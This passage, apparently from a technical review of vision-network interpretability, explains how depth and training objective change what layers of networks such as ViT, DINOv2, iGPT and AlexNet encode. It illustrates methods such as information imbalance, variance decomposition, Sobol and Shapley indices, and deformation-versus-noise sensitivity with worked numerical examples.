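To test for category, Mahaut and Baroni used ManyNames, a dataset in which several people have named the object in each picture. They chose 50 pictures at random, found the 10 nearest neighbours of each in early, middle and late layers, and compared the names. The score for two pictures is the Jaccard index, the number of names they share divided by the number of different names they have between them. If people called one picture "goose" and "bird" and another "duck" and "bird", the pictures share one name out of three, so the score is 0.33.

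The score rose with depth in ViT, ConvNeXt and DINOv2. In iGPT it was low throughout and highest in the middle layers. Taken together, the two tests give three different patterns:

| Network | Training objective | Grouping by low-level properties, early to late | Grouping by name, early to late |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Classification | Falls | Rises |
| ConvNeXt | Classification | Falls | Rises |
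| DINOv2 | Matching altered versions of a picture | Nearly steady | Rises |
| iGPT | Predicting the next pixel | Steady or rising | Low, with a peak in the middle |

DINOv2 shows that a layer can group pictures by category while still grouping them by colour or edges, because the layer's activations have enough dimensions for both.

A second experiment supports the result for iGPT. Mahaut and Baroni trained linear probes on every layer to classify images from three other datasets, including one of food and one of small, low-resolution pictures of objects. Accuracy rose with depth in the other three networks, but in iGPT it began to fall about halfway through the layers.

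*A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with another method, though it is not a fully independent check because Mahaut and Baroni also worked on it. The study used 1,000 pairs of photographs, each pair showing two different examples of one category, such as two accordions. It tested whether the first accordion's neighbours among the first photographs of the pairs corresponded to the second accordion's neighbours among the second photographs. The measure was information imbalance, which is near 0 when the neighbours correspond well and near 1 when they are unrelated.

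In DINOv2, the imbalance fell steadily with depth to about 0.35 around the last layer. In iGPT, it reached a minimum of about 0.65 at 42% of the network's depth, then rose to about 0.85 at the end. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that iGPT's last layers return to features that help predict pixels.

### Information imbalance

Shared properties and names show some of what each layer groups together, but only for properties someone has thought to measure. Information imbalance compares two layers without naming any property, by testing whether images that are close in one layer are also close in the other. *Ranking the information content of distance measures* (Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for data of any kind.

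For each picture, find its nearest neighbour in layer $A$. Then rank all the other pictures by their distance from the original picture in layer $B$, and note the rank of that neighbour. With $N$ pictures, the imbalance from $A$ to $B$ is

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N} \times \text{average rank in } B \text{ of the nearest neighbour in } A.$$

If every image has the same nearest neighbour in both layers, every rank is 1 and the imbalance is $2/N$, which is close to 0 for a large collection. If the two layers are unrelated, the average rank is $N/2$ and the imbalance is 1.

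This example uses six pictures and two layers with one unit each. The unit in layer $A$ outputs the warmth of the main colour, negative for cool and positive for warm. The unit in layer $B$ outputs the strength of the colour, regardless of whether it is warm or cool.

| Picture | $A$ | $B$ | Nearest in $A$ | Its rank in $B$ | Nearest in $B$ | Its rank in $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | −10 | 10 | Sky | 2 | Orange | 5 |
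| Sky | −7 | 7 | Sea | 2 | Orange | 5 |
| Fog | 0 | 0 | Sand | 1 | Sand | 1 |
| Sand | 1 | 1 | Fog | 1 | Fog | 1 |
| Wood | 3 | 3 | Sand | 1 | Sand | 1 |
| Orange | 8 | 8 | Wood | 3 | Sky | 4 |

The ranks in $B$ add up to 10, so their average is 1.67 and $\Delta(A \to B)$ = 2/6 × 1.67 = 0.56. The ranks in $A$ add up to 17, which gives $\Delta(B \to A)$ = 0.94. Layer $A$ therefore predicts layer $B$ much better than $B$ predicts $A$. This makes sense because you can get a colour's strength from its warmth score by dropping the sign, but you can't recover the sign from the strength.

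Mahaut and Baroni applied the measure to layers within and across their networks. Layers at similar relative depths usually predicted each other best, though large differences remained. The late layers of DINOv2 were hard to predict from ViT or ConvNeXt. Mahaut and Baroni suggest that this is partly because DINOv2 keeps low-level information. That explanation fits the neighbour counts, but we can't tell from the imbalance alone what the extra information is.

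The neighbours changed gradually from layer to layer in the transformers but irregularly in ConvNeXt. The irregularity remained with up to 100,000 pictures, so a small sample doesn't explain it. Probes for single categories were erratic in ConvNeXt too. For pizza, accuracy reached 100% in an early layer, fell to 50% for a few layers, and then repeatedly jumped back up. The probes are weaker evidence than the neighbour comparison, because the researchers tested them on a tenth of a set that has only 50 pictures per category. With about five pizza pictures in the test, a few errors could produce a large jump. Still, the irregularity is a reason not to describe a convolutional network from only one early, one middle and one late layer.

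### Training objective and depth

Depth alone does not explain why low-level properties fade, because they did not fade in all four networks. The most useful comparison is between ViT and DINOv2, which are both vision transformers. Low-level grouping declined in ViT, which was trained to classify, but stayed nearly steady in DINOv2. It also declined in ConvNeXt, which has a different design from ViT but the same kind of objective.

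The models' training tasks plausibly explain this. A classifier has to give the same answer for a goose on green grass and a goose on brown grass, so once it has identified the goose, its last layers don't need to keep the colour of the grass. iGPT has to predict a pixel, and nearby colours help predict it. DINOv2's training rewards it for distinguishing individual pictures as well as categories, and Mahaut and Baroni suggest that this favours keeping finer detail.

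However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because the networks also differ in size and training data. DINOv2 has about 1.1 billion weights and ViT about 300 million. Mahaut and Baroni acknowledge that DINOv2's size may let it hold more information. They also used information imbalance to compare other versions of these networks, but the low-level results come from only four networks.

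Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, made a more controlled comparison. They trained two sets of ResNet-50 networks on the same small pictures. One set learned to classify them, and the other used SimCLR, a method without labels that trains a network to recognise altered versions of a picture as the same picture and to distinguish them from other pictures. The researchers then measured, layer by layer, how closely the two sets matched in which pictures they represented as similar. The match was close in the intermediate layers and weakened rapidly in the last few, where each network fitted its own objective. This supports the idea that training objectives have their largest effect in late layers. The comparison is still imperfectly controlled, because the SimCLR networks trained for more than four times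 as many passes through the data and with stronger alterations.

The same study shows that training without labels doesn't necessarily preserve low-level properties. SimCLR's alterations include colour changes, and the alterations affected its layers less with depth, with the largest drop near the end. We would therefore expect colour to have less influence on neighbours in its late layers. Which properties a network preserves depends on which differences between pictures the objective rewards it for ignoring.

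The "nearly steady" result for DINOv2 may not hold for every low-level property. In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) trained linear probes to predict how much of a picture's variation in brightness lay in each of 12 bands of spatial frequency. They tested a smaller DINOv2 and two versions of CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions. When the probes used DINOv2's activations averaged over all patches, the average correlation between predicted and true values on ImageNet pictures was 0.75 halfway through the network and 0.60 at the end. It was 0.51 when they used the final layer's class token instead. The amount of low-level information a layer seems to contain can therefore depend on whether the probe uses the patch average or the class token.

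Kitessa and Zhao found the lowest correlation, 0.38, at the first step, which seems to contradict the idea that shallow layers carry the most low-level information. This is probably largely because they averaged the layer's activations over the patches. The activations at that step are weighted sums of pixels, so their average describes only the average patch and loses most of the detail. Both CLIP networks also had their highest correlations in the middle layers. Since the study included no ordinary classifier, it can't show whether frequency information declines more steeply in classifiers than in other networks.

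### Finding the same object again

Ng, Yang and Davis (2015), in *Exploiting Local Features from Deep Networks for Image Retrieval*, showed that lower layers of a classifier often did better than the last layers at finding the same object or scene. Many researchers at the time thought the last layers were best both for this and for finding images of the same category. Finding the same building or holiday scene needs details that a category search can ignore. Ng and colleagues summarised the activations of each layer of GoogLeNet, a convolutional classifier, and used them to search 1,491 holiday photographs. An intermediate layer scored 82.0% and the last layer scored 68.5% on a measure that rewards placing correct matches near the top of the list. For landmarks in Oxford and Paris, the best layers were deeper but still not the last.

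The result also depended on the size of the picture. When Ng and colleagues doubled its width and height, higher layers of GoogLeNet worked better than lower ones for the landmarks. Each unit's receptive field then covered a smaller part of the building, so even the higher layers could respond to local detail. The neighbours a layer finds therefore depend on both its place in the network and the scale of the objects in the picture.

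Later work confirms that the best layer depends on the task, but it also shows that the last layer is sometimes best for finding a particular object. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared vision transformers trained in six ways. In those trained with labels or captions, the last layer was nearly always best for finding landmarks. Somewhat earlier layers often worked best for tasks that involve matching small parts of objects.

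Large recent networks show a similar division. In *DINOv3* (2025), a successor to DINOv2, classification improved smoothly with depth, while distance estimation, object tracking and matching points across views worked best around layer 32, though the last layer was only slightly worse. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger effect in a network trained to match pictures and videos with text. The network's best features for tasks such as object detection and depth estimation were in intermediate layers, and the best layer differed from task to task. The researchers brought those features to the network's output with extra training, which is further evidence that what the last layer keeps depends on a network's objective as well as its depth.

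## Dividing a layer's variation among position, shape, viewpoint and colour

Changing one property of a picture at a time can separate properties that tend to occur together in photographs, such as geese and green grass. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, ran an early test of this kind on a network much like AlexNet. They separately varied the vertical position, scale and rotation of five photographs. For each changed picture, they measured the Euclidean distance between its activations and those for the original, in the first layer and in the seventh, the last before the category scores.

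Small changes to the image strongly affected the first layer. They affected the seventh layer less, and for shifts and rescaling the effect there grew roughly in proportion to the size of the change. The probability of the correct category was stable under shifts and rescaling but generally not under rotation. One exception was a photograph of an entertainment centre, which has rotational symmetry.

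Training may explain part of this difference. The training pictures included mirrored copies and crops from the centre and corners of each photograph, but no rotated copies, so the network was trained to ignore only shifts and mirroring. Rotation may also be harder to ignore. *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons* reports that neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area of the monkey brain, become invariant to size and position earlier in their response than to rotation and viewpoint. Deep networks showed a similar order.

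Five photographs are a small sample. Raw distances in two layers also have no common unit, so the shapes of the curves are more informative than their heights. Each change affected the whole picture uniformly, whereas smooth deformations move different parts by different amounts. Changing one property at a time also can't show whether the effect of a shift depends on what is in the picture. Testing that requires varying at least two properties in every combination.

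### Splitting the variance

Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, used computer-generated images in which they could set each property, or factor, independently. They then divided the variance of a layer's activations among the factors.

Let $F(\theta)$ be the layer's activations for a picture with settings $\theta = (\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_N)$, minus the average activations over all the pictures. For factor $k$, let $F_k(t)$ be the average of $F$ over all pictures in which that factor has the value $t$. If factor 1 is position, $F_1(\text{left})$ is the average for everything on the left, whatever its shape. The residual $\Delta$ is whatever these averages leave out:

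$$F(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} F_k(\theta_k) + \Delta(\theta).$$

This equation holds by definition. The useful result is that the variances also add up:

$$\operatorname{var}(F) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \operatorname{var}(F_k) + \operatorname{var}(\Delta).$$

Here the variance is the average squared length of a list of numbers. Squaring the sum in the first equation gives the squared terms plus the products of every pair of different terms, so we need to show that these products average to zero. Every position occurs equally often with every shape, so the average of $F_1 \cdot F_2$ is the average of $F_1$ times the average of $F_2$, and both are zero. For the product of $F_1$ and $\Delta$, if we hold the position fixed and average over the shapes, $F$ averages to $F_1$ and $F_2$ averages to zero, so $\Delta$ averages to $F_1 - F_1 - 0 = 0$. The same argument works for $F_2$ and $\Delta$. These arguments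 fail if some combinations of position and shape are more common than others, so the method needs controlled pictures.

Suppose a layer has one unit, and the pictures show a tall or a wide rectangle on the left or the right. The unit's mean activation is 12.

| Rectangle | Activation | Minus the mean | Position part | Shape part | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tall, left | 24 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
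| Tall, right | 8 | −4 | −5 | 4 | −3 |
| Wide, left | 10 | −2 | 5 | −4 | −3 |
| Wide, right | 6 | −6 | −5 | −4 | 3 |
| Average square | | 50 | 25 | 16 | 9 |

Position accounts for 25/50 = 50% of the variance, shape for 32% and the residual for 18%. The residual measures the interaction between position and shape. Moving the rectangle from left to right lowers the activation by 16 if the rectangle is tall but by only 4 if it is wide. Without interaction, the activation would fall by 10 in both cases and the residual would be zero.

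A residual is not noise and can make up all of a unit's variance. It does for the third unit in the invented cat-or-dog classifier, whose activation depends on the combination of light and pose, not on either alone.

### A rectangle in different places

Aubry and Russell first applied the method to a black rectangle on a white background. They varied its position (36 values) and its aspect ratio (12 values, from tall to wide), and kept its area at about 7% of the picture. They recorded the responses of three late layers of AlexNet: the last pooling step (pool5) and the two fully connected layers after it (fc6 and fc7).

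| Layer | Position | Aspect ratio | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool5 | 49.8% | 9.5% | 40.8% |
| fc6 | 45.1% | 22.3% | 32.6% |
| fc7 | 33.9% | 37.0% | 29.1% |

Position's share of the variation fell by about a third, and aspect ratio's share nearly quadrupled. Aubry and Russell conclude that the later layers respond more to shape and less to location. The residual also fell, so the combined effect of position and shape was closer to the sum of their separate effects.

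However, fc7 is still far from invariant to position. A layer's sensitivity to position is the square root of a ratio between two expected squared distances. The first is between two pictures with the same shape and randomly chosen positions, and the second is between two pictures chosen at random. The first equals twice the sum of the position and residual variances, because the shape part stays the same, and the second equals twice the total variance. Position and residual together make up 90.6% of the variance at pool5 and 63.0% at fc7, so sensitivity to position falls from 0.95 to 0.79, a smaller drop than the position share alone suggests. By the same calculation, sensitivity to aspect ratio rises from 0.71 to 0.81.

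### Chairs, cars and their colours

To get more realistic pictures, Aubry and Russell rendered 3D models of chairs, cars, sofas, toilets and beds, with between 191 and 1,261 models in each category. They call the choice of model within a category "style". In each test they combined style with one other factor, such as direction of view (36 directions around the object), position (36 positions) or size (40 sizes).

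They compared three networks: AlexNet, trained to classify objects; Places, a network of the same design trained to classify scenes; and VGG CNN-S, an object classifier from the same Oxford group as VGG-16. The table shows how the shares changed from pool5 to fc7, averaged over the five categories. "Viewpoint" is also averaged over the separate tests of 3D rotation, position and size, and the style and residual columns come from those tests.

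| Network | Viewpoint | Style | Residual | Object colour | Background colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 26.8% → 17.8% | 26.8% → 49.4% | 46.8% → 32.9% | 23.4% → 34.9% | 24.3% → 35.1% |
| AlexNet | 26.4% → 15.6% | 28.2% → 49.4% | 45.0% → 35.0% | 23.2% → 24.0% | 17.3% → 14.4% |
| VGG CNN-S | 21.2% → 12.3% | 26.4% → 56.2% | 52.4% → 31.5% | 15.0% → 25.0% | 9.1% → 14.3% |

Like the share of the rectangle's position, the share of viewpoint fell in all three networks as the share of style rose. The share of colour instead rose in Places and VGG CNN-S, while in AlexNet it changed little for the object and fell slightly for the background.

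This need not conflict with Mahaut and Baroni's finding that late layers of classifiers group photographs less by low-level properties, because the two experiments measured different things. Mahaut and Baroni's photographs covered many categories, and differences between categories can account for most of the variation in a late layer. Aubry and Russell used a single category in each test, so those differences were absent. They also recorded only late layers, so their results can't show whether colour accounts for a larger share of the variation near the input.

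By fc7, colour accounted for a larger share of the variation in the scene classifier than in the object classifiers. Object and background colour had about equal shares in the scene classifier, while the object's colour had a larger share than the background's in the object classifiers. Aubry and Russell suggest that colour is more informative about the type of scene than about the category of an object, and that an object's colour helps to classify it more than the background's does. AlexNet and Places have the same design, so the difference between them probably comes from the training pictures and labels.

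Two tests with photographs support the viewpoint results. The first used ETH-80, which contains photographs of 80 objects in eight categories, with each object shown from 41 viewpoints. In AlexNet, rotation's share of the variation fell from 35.4% at pool5 to 29.5% at fc7, while style's share rose from 21.6% to 30.5%. These shares changed in the same directions as for rendered objects, but by smaller amounts.

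In the second, Aubry and Russell used AlexNet's activations to match each of 1,000 chair photographs to the most similar of about 180,000 rendered views. The match was within 20 degrees of the correct orientation for 60% of photographs at pool5, 39% at fc6 and 26% at fc7. If all orientations were equally common, random guessing would succeed about 11% of the time. Some information about orientation therefore remains at fc7, but it has less influence on which pictures produce similar activations than it does at pool5 or fc6.

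### What the percentages depend on

A factor's share of the variation depends on how widely the experimenter varies it. Suppose the unit in the two-by-two example responds in proportion to position, and we place the rectangles twice as far apart. The position part and the residual both double, so their variances rise to 100 and 36, while the variance for shape stays at 16. Position now accounts for 66% of the total instead of 50%, although the network hasn't changed. Aubry and Russell note that the shares do not depend on how many values they sample for each factor, but this holds only if the range stays the same.

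A larger share for style than for viewpoint at a single layer does not show that the network is more sensitive to style, because a narrower range of chairs would have given style a smaller share. Comparisons between layers are safer because every layer processes the same pictures. But the percentages must add up to 100, so a factor's share can fall merely because variation due to another factor has grown.

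The shares also depend on the design of the pictures. Aubry and Russell ran another test in which they varied the colours of a central square and its background. At fc7, the background's colour had a larger share than the square's in all three networks (39.9% against 19.2% in AlexNet). In the rendered scenes, the object's colour had had the larger share in the two object classifiers. The reversal could be due to the size and plainness of the background, or to the fact that a plain square doesn't belong to a category the networks had learned.

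### Position can become easier to read

Position may become easier to decode with depth even if it accounts for less of a layer's variation. *Deep CNNs and the Ventral Visual Stream* (Yamins, 2025) describes a 2016 study in which Hong, Yamins, Majaj and DiCarlo trained readouts on each of six layers of a network to estimate properties of an object in a complex scene. Estimates of the object's horizontal position, size and rotation improved at every layer, as did recognition of its category. Estimates of position also improved while the network was learning to classify, even though classification rewards it for giving the same answer wherever the object is.

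The study found the same pattern in monkeys. Readouts from the inferior temporal cortex estimated position, size and pose better than readouts from V4, an earlier visual area, or from a model of V1, the first visual area of the cortex. But for simple striped patches, the model of V1 gave the best estimates of position and orientation. Yamins concludes that properties such as position are not so low-level when the objects and backgrounds are complex. This is probably because a simple readout can locate a striped patch by its contrast, but a cluttered photograph has contrast everywhere, so earlier processing has to separate the object from the background first.

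Position can become easier to decode while its share of the variance falls, because decoding also depends on whether position varies separately from other properties. Suppose that in a shallow layer, position and style affect the same unit. Position adds +3 for an object on the right and −3 for one on the left, and style adds +4 or −4. An object on the right then gives 7 or −1, and one on the left gives 1 or −7, so the best single threshold classifies only three of the four cases correctly. In a deep layer, one unit gives +4 or −4 for style, and another gives +1 or −1 for position. Position is now perfectly decodable, but its share of the variance has fallen from 9/25 = 36% to 1/17 = 6%.

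Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, measure these two changes separately. Let $a$ be the variance that a factor causes along the directions in which other factors also vary the activations, $b$ the variance it causes along other directions, and $c$ the variance that the other factors cause. Then

$$\text{factorization} = 1 - \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad \text{invariance} = 1 - \frac{a+b}{a+b+c}.$$

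In the shallow layer of the example, $a$ = 9, $b$ = 0 and $c$ = 16, so position has a factorization of 0 and an invariance of 0.64. In the deep layer, $a$ = 0, $b$ = 1 and $c$ = 16, so factorization rises to 1 and invariance to 0.94. A layer can have high invariance to a factor in this sense and still represent that factor clearly.

Lindsey and Issa found that factorization and invariance both increased for position from V4 to the inferior temporal cortex. To test how much factorization matters for recognising objects, they mathematically rotated the recorded responses so that the differences between objects overlapped more with the variation among pictures of the same object. This left invariance unchanged but made the object's identity much harder to decode.

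They then measured a range of networks with 4,000 pictures that varied the background, the lighting, the object's pose or the camera viewpoint, one at a time. In the final layers, trained networks had higher factorization for all four factors than a ResNet-50 with random weights. Training typically increased invariance to background and lighting but reduced it for pose and viewpoint. This is compatible with the falling viewpoint share in Aubry and Russell's results, because they compared successive layers of trained networks, not trained networks with an untrained one. Together, the results suggest that a trained network may depend more on viewpoint than an untrained one at the same depth, even though viewpoint's share falls towards the output.

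*Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar, 2026) also supports the idea that learning to identify objects can make position easier to decode. The researchers compared three monkeys trained to distinguish eight objects with three untrained ones. Readouts from the trained monkeys' inferior temporal cortex were about 21% more accurate for position and 50% more accurate for size, though the training had rewarded neither. There was no significant difference for rotation. The researchers also trained 208 networks on the same task. The networks whose object responses changed most like the monkeys' also best predicted the gains for position and size.

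### Many modifications at once

Aubry and Russell combined only two factors at a time, so they could use every combination. This soon becomes impractical with more factors, since five factors with 36 values each would need over 60 million pictures. Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, sampled combinations instead. They modified ImageNet photographs in 12 ways and studied AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. One set of modifications consisted of erasing a rectangle, sharpening, blurring, converting to grey, and shifting the picture so that pixels leaving one side reappeared on the other. The other consisted of changing brightness, contrast, saturation or hue, mirroring or rotating the picture, and blurring an oval region. The category of the photograph and the order of the modifications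 were also variables.

They measured the contribution of each variable with Sobol indices and Shapley values. The first-order Sobol index of variable $x_i$ for a unit with activation $f$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{var}\left(\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i]\right)}{\operatorname{var}(f)},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i]$ is the average activation for a given value of $x_i$. This is the same share that Aubry and Russell calculated, but for one unit instead of a whole layer. The total Sobol index adds every interaction that involves the variable. In the rectangle example, position has a first-order index of 50% and a total index of 50% + 18% = 68%. Total indices can add up to more than 100%, because each interaction counts towards every variable in it.

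Shapley values divide the interactions among the variables instead. A variable's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the explained variance when the variables are included one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. In the example, position adds 25 if it comes first and 34 if it comes second, when it raises the explained variance from 16 to 50. Its Shapley value is the average, 29.5, or 59% of the total.

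| Measure | Position | Shape | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol index | 50% | 32% | 82% |
| Total Sobol index | 68% | 50% | 118% |
| Shapley value | 59% | 41% | 100% |

Shapley values also work when the variables are not independent. Kharyuk and colleagues needed this because they wanted to leave out some modifications at random to keep the pictures recognisable. The strength of a modification then depends on whether the program applies it, so the variances no longer simply add up.

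In all three networks, the first-order index of category rose with depth, and the contribution of the modifications generally fell. This extends the trend in Aubry and Russell's results to earlier layers and to many modifications at once. A simple classifier could identify which variable a sensitivity map belonged to at the first point of measurement, but its accuracy fell in deeper layers. Erasing remained the easiest modification to identify, even deep in the networks.

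Despite this decline, some units deep in the networks remained sensitive to simple modifications, and sensitivity sometimes increased with depth. All three networks responded strongly to the removal of colour. Their answers also depended on colour, with AlexNet's accuracy falling from 56.3% on the original photographs to 34.0% on grey ones and 33.9% on those with altered hue. Mirroring lowered AlexNet's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, yet the Shapley values showed clear patterns of sensitivity to mirroring within the convolutional layers.

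Kharyuk and colleagues tested the sensitivity values by using them to alter activations while the networks were running, for example by weakening the most sensitive ones. If the values are right, altering activations according to their sensitivity to blur should affect accuracy differently on blurred pictures than on the originals. First-order indices and Shapley values had their best results for blur, grey conversion, erasing and hue, though not in every network. They failed the test for mirroring and often did not separate one colour change from another. Total indices failed in most cases, presumably because they include so many interactions.

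The results also depend on the range of each factor. Rotations were limited to 10 degrees either way, while the changes of hue covered the whole colour circle. The results therefore can't show that the networks are inherently more sensitive to hue than to rotation. That comparison would need graded modifications that change the pixels by equal amounts.

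## Why depth and training change the response to deformation and noise

Petrini and colleagues compared each layer's response to smooth warping with its response to random noise of the same size. In untrained networks, every layer responded about equally to the two. In accurate trained networks, the response to warping weakened with depth relative to the response to noise. Training doesn't change a network's filter widths, pooling steps or theoretical receptive fields, so comparing the network before and after training helps show why its layers differ.

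### Three possible causes

Suppose an edge in a photograph moves by three pixels, and the activations of a shallow layer change much more than those of a deep layer. There are three plausible explanations:

- Receptive fields grow with depth. An edge that moves three pixels may leave a field 6 pixels wide, but will usually stay inside one 100 pixels wide.
- Pooling layers discard exact position. Max-pooling gives the same output after some small shifts, and several pooling layers in a row can absorb larger ones.
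- Training to classify rewards dropping whatever varies within a category. Dogs hold their ears in different positions but have the same label, so weights that remove this difference can reduce errors.

| Cause | Prediction for an untrained network | Prediction for each depth |
|---|---|---|
| Growing receptive fields | Sensitivity to deformation falls with depth, as in a trained network | A gradual fall as the fields widen |
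| Pooling layers | Sensitivity falls, but only in networks with pooling | A drop at each pooling layer |
| Training to classify | Sensitivity doesn't fall with depth | A fall that appears only with training, with or without pooling layers |

The causes may also work together. For example, training might produce weights that make a unit insensitive to position, but only within its receptive field.

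### Deformation and noise of equal size

A smooth deformation moves each part of a picture slightly, and neighbouring parts move by nearly the same amount, as on a gently stretched rubber sheet. If $\tau(s)$ is the displacement at point $s$, the deformed picture is

$$(\tau x)(s) = x(s-\tau(s)).$$

Petrini and colleagues built random displacements from waves. With $u$ and $v$ running from 0 to 1 across and down the picture, the horizontal displacement is

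$$\tau_u(u,v) = \sum_{i^2+j^2\le c^2} C_{ij}\sin(i\pi u)\sin(j\pi v),$$

and the vertical displacement has the same form. Each $C_{ij}$ is a random number with variance proportional to $1/(i^2+j^2)$, so broad waves tend to be stronger than narrow ones. The sines are zero at the borders, which keeps the frame of the picture in place. The cut-off $c$ limits how quickly the displacement can vary from place to place.

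The researchers set the typical displacement to one pixel. With much smaller displacements, the results depended on how the program filled in brightness values between pixels. With much larger ones, the picture could break into pieces.

For comparison, they added random noise $\eta$ to every pixel, scaled so that the noisy picture was as far from the original as a typical deformed one. If $f$ gives the activations of a layer, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are unrelated pictures, the three measures are

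$$D=\frac{\langle\|f(\tau x)-f(x)\|^2\rangle}{\langle\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|^2\rangle},\qquad G=\frac{\langle\|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|^2\rangle}{\langle\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|^2\rangle},\qquad R=\frac{D}{G}.$$

The angle brackets stand for a typical value over many pictures and random changes. $D$ and $G$ are the squares of the layer's sensitivities to deformation and to noise. Suppose that deformation moves a layer's activations by 2, noise moves them by 10, and the activations for unrelated pictures are 20 apart. The sensitivities are then 2/20 = 0.1 and 10/20 = 0.5, so $D$ = 0.01, $G$ = 0.25 and $R$ = 0.04.

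### The ratio before and after training

Before training, $R$ was close to 1 at every depth. After training, it fell steadily from layer to layer. At the output of ResNets and EfficientNets, two families of convolutional networks, it was generally between 0.01 and 0.1, so deformation moved the output about a tenth to a third as far as noise did. $R$ was similar when Petrini and colleagues left out the shifted and mirrored copies that training pictures usually include, so these copies were not the main reason for the fall.

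They also compared 15 network designs on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories. The share of test pictures that a network misclassified was approximately

$$\text{test error} \approx 0.2\sqrt{R}.$$

This gives an error of 20% for $R$ = 1 and 4% for $R$ = 0.04. The table shows the correlation between the logarithm of each measure and the logarithm of test error on five datasets. A negative correlation means that networks with a higher value of the measure tended to make fewer errors.

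| Dataset | $D$ | $G$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | −0.85 | 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.72 | −0.68 | 0.94 |
| SVHN (digits) | 0.87 | −0.28 | 0.81 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.71 | −0.43 | 0.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 categories) | 0.69 | −0.66 | 0.74 |

The relationship is strongest for CIFAR-10, and for SVHN $D$ alone correlates with errors slightly better than $R$ does. A correlation across designs can't show that lowering $R$ would reduce errors. Still, the better networks were more sensitive to noise, which is surprising if we expect a good classifier to ignore any small change.

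A low $R$ can therefore come from a high $G$ as well as from a low $D$. When Petrini and colleagues trained networks on more pictures, $G$ always rose, while $D$ rose or fell depending on the network and dataset. $R$ began to fall only once there were about 1,000 training pictures.

Some older designs didn't follow the pattern. In a fully connected network with four hidden layers, $R$ grew during training, even though every unit in such a network can respond to the whole picture from the first layer. Wide receptive fields and training to classify were therefore not enough to lower $R$, at least with training sets of this size. Pooling layers weren't enough either. LeNet, a 1989 network with two convolutional layers, had them, but its $R$ fell only to about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and stayed above 1 on the other datasets.

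### Networks without pooling layers

Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) tested the role of pooling more directly in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*. They trained versions of a VGG network on ImageNet with and without max-pooling. The versions without max-pooling used convolutions of stride 2 to reduce the grid of units. To deform a picture, the researchers moved a 5 × 5 grid of control points by up to 10 pixels in each direction and smoothly shifted the pixels between them. They measured the cosine distance between each layer's activations before and after the deformation, relative to the distance between unrelated pictures.

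Before training, the networks with max-pooling were less sensitive to deformation than those without, as the pooling explanation predicts. But training made them considerably more sensitive, and they ended with nearly the same pattern across layers as the networks without pooling. Five ways of reducing the grid gave similar results on CIFAR-10. Pooling layers therefore have little influence on how sensitive a network is to deformation after training.

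This is compatible with the finding that $R$ is about 1 before training, because Ruderman and colleagues measured sensitivity to deformation alone. Pooling can also average out noise, so it can lower $D$ and $G$ together and leave their ratio unchanged.

If pooling layers don't determine the final pattern, the filters might. A smooth filter, whose neighbouring weights are similar, partly averages over position. Ruderman and colleagues found that an untrained network was less sensitive to deformation when its random filters were smoother. They also trained networks on tasks in which each category consisted of warped copies of a single handwritten digit. Networks that had to ignore stronger warping developed smoother filters.

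Training on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 also made the filters smoother, and different designs reached similar levels of smoothness. When the researchers assigned the training labels at random, smoothness depended largely on how the network reduced its grid. This supports the third explanation, because random labels don't reward a network for ignoring differences within real categories.

### Pooling over space and over channels

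Tomasini and colleagues distinguish two operations that can make a network ignore deformation. Spatial pooling combines one channel's activations at neighbouring positions. A convolution can do this without a pooling layer if all the weights in its filter are equal. For example, a filter of 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 replaces each number in a row with the average of three. Suppose a single bright pixel moves one place to the right:

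| | Original row | Row after the move | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 0 9 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 9 0 0 0 | 1 |
| After one convolution | 0 0 3 3 3 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 3 3 3 0 0 | 0.33 |
| After two convolutions | 0 1 2 3 2 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 2 3 2 1 0 | 0.16 |

To calculate $D$, we use two rows whose bright pixels are far apart as the unrelated pictures. After two convolutions, shifting the bright pixel changes six numbers by 1 each, so the squared distance between the original and shifted rows is 6. The squared distance between the unrelated rows is 38, so $D = 6/38 \approx 0.16$. Each convolution spreads the bright pixel over a wider area, so the original and shifted versions overlap more.

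Channel pooling combines different channels at the same position. Suppose one channel has the filter −1, 1 and another has 1, −1. For the row 0 0 5 5, the first channel gives 0 5 0 after rectification and the second gives 0 0 0. For the mirrored row 5 5 0 0, the outputs swap. If the next layer adds the two channels, the result is 0 5 0 for both rows, so mirroring does not change it. Averaging each channel over neighbouring positions would not remove the difference between the rows. With suitable filters, channel pooling can also remove the effects of small rotations, stretches and shears, which are part of most smooth deformations.

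Tomasini and colleagues tested which operation trained networks use by randomly rewiring the connections between the channels of successive layers, without changing the weights inside each filter. This disrupts channel pooling but preserves spatial pooling. After rewiring, $R$ should still fall with depth as it did before if the networks used only spatial pooling, and stay constant if they used only channel pooling. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the result was between these two predictions, so both operations contribute.

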